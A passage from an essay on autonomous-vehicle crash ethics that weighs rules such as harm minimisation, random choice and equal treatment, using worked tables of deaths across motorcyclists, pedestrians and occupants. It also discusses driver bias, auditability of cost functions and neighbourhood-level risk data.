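In Bracanović's example, four partygoers are riding home at dawn when their AV must either sacrifice them or hit three construction workers on their way to work. The rule saves the partygoers because there are more of them. He thinks this is unjust, partly because work is a necessity and parties are a luxury. That part of the argument is weak because an AV cannot detect why people are travelling, and taking one home from a party is a responsible choice. The difference in exposure is more persuasive because it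 applies to pedestrians in general.

Bracanović then considers adding personal details such as age, health and number of dependants, but rejects this as discriminatory and probably unworkable. He doubts that any rule will be generally acceptable and would rather engineers made such choices unnecessary. He overlooks the simpler option of having the planner give extra weight to everyone outside the vehicle, without knowing anything else about them. With four passengers inside and three workers outside, any weight above 1.33 would protect the workers. The European ban on ranking people outside the car below its passengers would allow this. The weight would still be crude, since it would favour a rich jogger over a poor passenger in a shared taxi.

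### Random choice and equal treatment

Two remedies avoid ranking people. One leaves the choice to chance, and the other ignores the differences between people. To test both on the motorcyclists, suppose that a collision kills 40 per cent of riders with helmets and 60 per cent of those without. The table shows the expected deaths in 1,000 such cases.

| Rule | Deaths with helmet | Deaths without helmet | Total |
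|---|---|---|---|
| Always hit the rider with the helmet | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Always hit the rider without one | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Toss a fair coin | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Hit the rider with the helmet 60% of the time | 240 | 240 | 480 |

Flipping a coin leads to 100 more deaths than minimising harm. It gives both riders the same chance of being hit, but not the same chance of dying. The 60 per cent lottery equalises the chance of dying, but it also removes the safety advantage of wearing a helmet in these crashes. A designer who wants a fair lottery therefore has to decide whether to equalise the chance of being hit or the chance of dying.

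Lin objects that leaving the choice to chance means choosing between lives without deliberation, when there may be reasons to prefer one option. Liu's article first suggests chance as a buffer against patterns that burden particular groups, but then calls added randomness "a lazy approach" that only moves the problem elsewhere. The second view is more accurate for a whole fleet, because random choice does not change how often each group ends up in a dilemma. If cyclists are one of the two possible victims in 800 cases and motorcyclists in 100, cars that choose at random with equal odds will still hit about 400 cyclists and 50 motorcyclists.

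Under strict equal treatment, the planner would ignore helmets, so it would no longer penalise people for wearing them. But equal treatment, including the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics, can still leave some groups at greater risk. Goodall quotes older American figures showing that, in crashes between two cars, a woman was 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Equal treatment also does not help people whom the detectors miss.

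Failing to use information may also create legal liability. The Open Roboethics initiative quotes Lin's warning that a company could be liable if its car had data that might have saved a life but didn't use it. Lin suggests that the car may need to avoid collecting the data at all.

### Safer for everyone but less equal

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes Germany's ethics code, under which automated driving should be licensed only if it promises less harm than human driving. Like Britain's comparison with careful drivers, this test considers only total harm, so a system could pass even if it greatly changed who bears the risk.

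Suppose 100 car occupants and 50 pedestrians die each year on a city's roads. After AVs replace human drivers, 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians die each year (fleet A in the table). Both groups are safer, but the pedestrians' share of deaths has risen from a third to two thirds. Fleet B gives pedestrians more weight, and fleet C gives up most of the protection for occupants to keep the pedestrians' share at a third. In every case, people travel 10 billion km by car and 1 billion km on foot.

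| Measure | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant deaths | 100 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 50 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Total deaths | 150 | 60 | 62 | 120 |
| Pedestrians' share of deaths | 33% | 67% | 52% | 33% |
| Fall in occupant deaths | – | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Fall in pedestrian deaths | – | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Occupant deaths per billion km | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
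| Pedestrian deaths per billion km | 50 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Difference between the two rates | 40 | 38 | 29 | 32 |
| Pedestrian rate ÷ occupant rate | 5 | 20 | 10.7 | 5 |

Replacing human drivers with fleet A is an improvement by several measures. Total deaths fall, neither group does worse, and the group at greater risk per kilometre becomes safer. The difference between the two rates also narrows slightly, from 40 to 38. The change looks worse by other measures. The pedestrians' share of deaths doubles, their deaths fall by a much smaller percentage than the other group's, and the ratio between the rates rises from 5 to 20. A carmaker and a pedestrians' group could therefore make opposite claims about the gap, both truthful, because it narrows when measured as a difference and quadruples when measured as a ratio.

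The best fleet also depends on the measure. Fleet A has the fewest total deaths. Fleet B is best for the group at greater risk and has the smallest difference between the rates. Only C keeps the pedestrians' share constant and cuts both groups' deaths by the same percentage. The German commission sets "in equal measure" as a condition for programming that reduces injuries. If that means equal percentages and applies to the whole fleet, only C satisfies it. Yet 60 more occupants die with C than with A, and no additional pedestrians are saved. Philosophers call this levelling down, and few people would choose it.

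A rise in pedestrians' share of deaths therefore doesn't justify rejecting a fleet, but it is a good reason to look for a better one. If engineers could cut pedestrian deaths to 10 while keeping occupant deaths at 20, pedestrians' share would return to a third and both groups' deaths would have fallen by 80 per cent. Walking a kilometre would still be five times as dangerous as travelling it by car. Equal percentage cuts preserve the ratio between two risks, so if the risks start out unequal, no fleet can cut them by the same percentage and also make them equal unless it eliminates deaths altogether.

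The realistic choice is between A and B. Compared with A, fleet B kills ten more occupants and eight fewer pedestrians, so a designer will prefer it only if a pedestrian's death counts more than 1.25 times as much as an occupant's. Another approach is to follow radiation protection, which Goodall discusses as a model. Its principles are that there must be a good reason for the exposure, the total should be kept low, and each person's dose must stay under a limit. A regulator could similarly require fewer deaths than under human driving, then minimise the total subject to a cap on each group's risk. A cap of 35 deaths per billion km would leave only fleet B. Someone would still have to choose the cap, but they could publish and defend it.

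### Comparison with human drivers

Defenders of explicit rules can reply that human driving is not neutral either. Liu's argument assumes that drivers' reactions vary enough to prevent a strong pattern. The IEET essay notes that nobody has verified this assumption, which may be hard to check until AVs dominate the roads. If most drivers share a prejudice, their separate reactions will not cancel out.

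There is evidence that ordinary drivers share a racial bias. In an experiment in Portland, Oregon, published in 2015, Tara Goddard and colleagues had Black and white men wait at the same crossing. About twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32 per cent longer. The experiment was small and measured whether drivers yielded, rather than deaths. It still shows that an assessor should compare a fleet with real drivers rather than an imaginary unbiased one.

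A written rule is also easier to correct than the habits of millions of drivers. If an audit shows that a cost function gives cyclists too little weight, the developer can raise that weight and update every vehicle. Liu accepts that discrimination caused by hand-written code may be easier to put right.

This advantage depends on someone being able to inspect the rule. Liu cites a Wisconsin case in which a judge sentenced a man partly on a risk score whose formula the company that produced it kept secret. A carmaker could also keep its cost function secret, and a planner trained end to end may have no written formula to disclose. Regulators therefore need access to the software or the means to test its behaviour, along with injury figures for each group of road users.

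### Risk and service across neighbourhoods

Those figures should also cover neighbourhoods. American pedestrians die at higher rates in poorer areas, and AVs could reduce that difference or leave it in place, depending on where they drive and what traffic they replace. Suppose AVs injure one pedestrian per 10 million miles and human drivers injure four. If AVs replace 10 million miles of human driving in a district, three fewer pedestrians are injured there. If the same miles are extra traffic, such as empty taxis driving to passengers elsewhere, one more is injured, and the district's residents could bear that risk without ever using the taxis.

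The injury reductions Waymo publishes are averages over all its miles. They separate pedestrians from cyclists but cannot show whether poor and rich neighbourhoods benefit equally. In 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission ordered robotaxi companies to report where trips begin and end and how well they serve disadvantaged communities. Those reports can be used to compare access to rides across neighbourhoods, but not injuries.

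To check whether the neighbourhoods that bear the risk also get the benefit, an assessor would need to know how many trips each neighbourhood's residents take in AVs, how many miles AVs drive there, how much human driving they replace, and how many people they injure. Injuries in any one neighbourhood will be few, so the assessor would have to combine data from several years or similar areas, and could add near misses from the vehicles' logs. Without this evidence, a citywide fall in injuries would not show whether the people who live with the most AV traffic share in the benefit.
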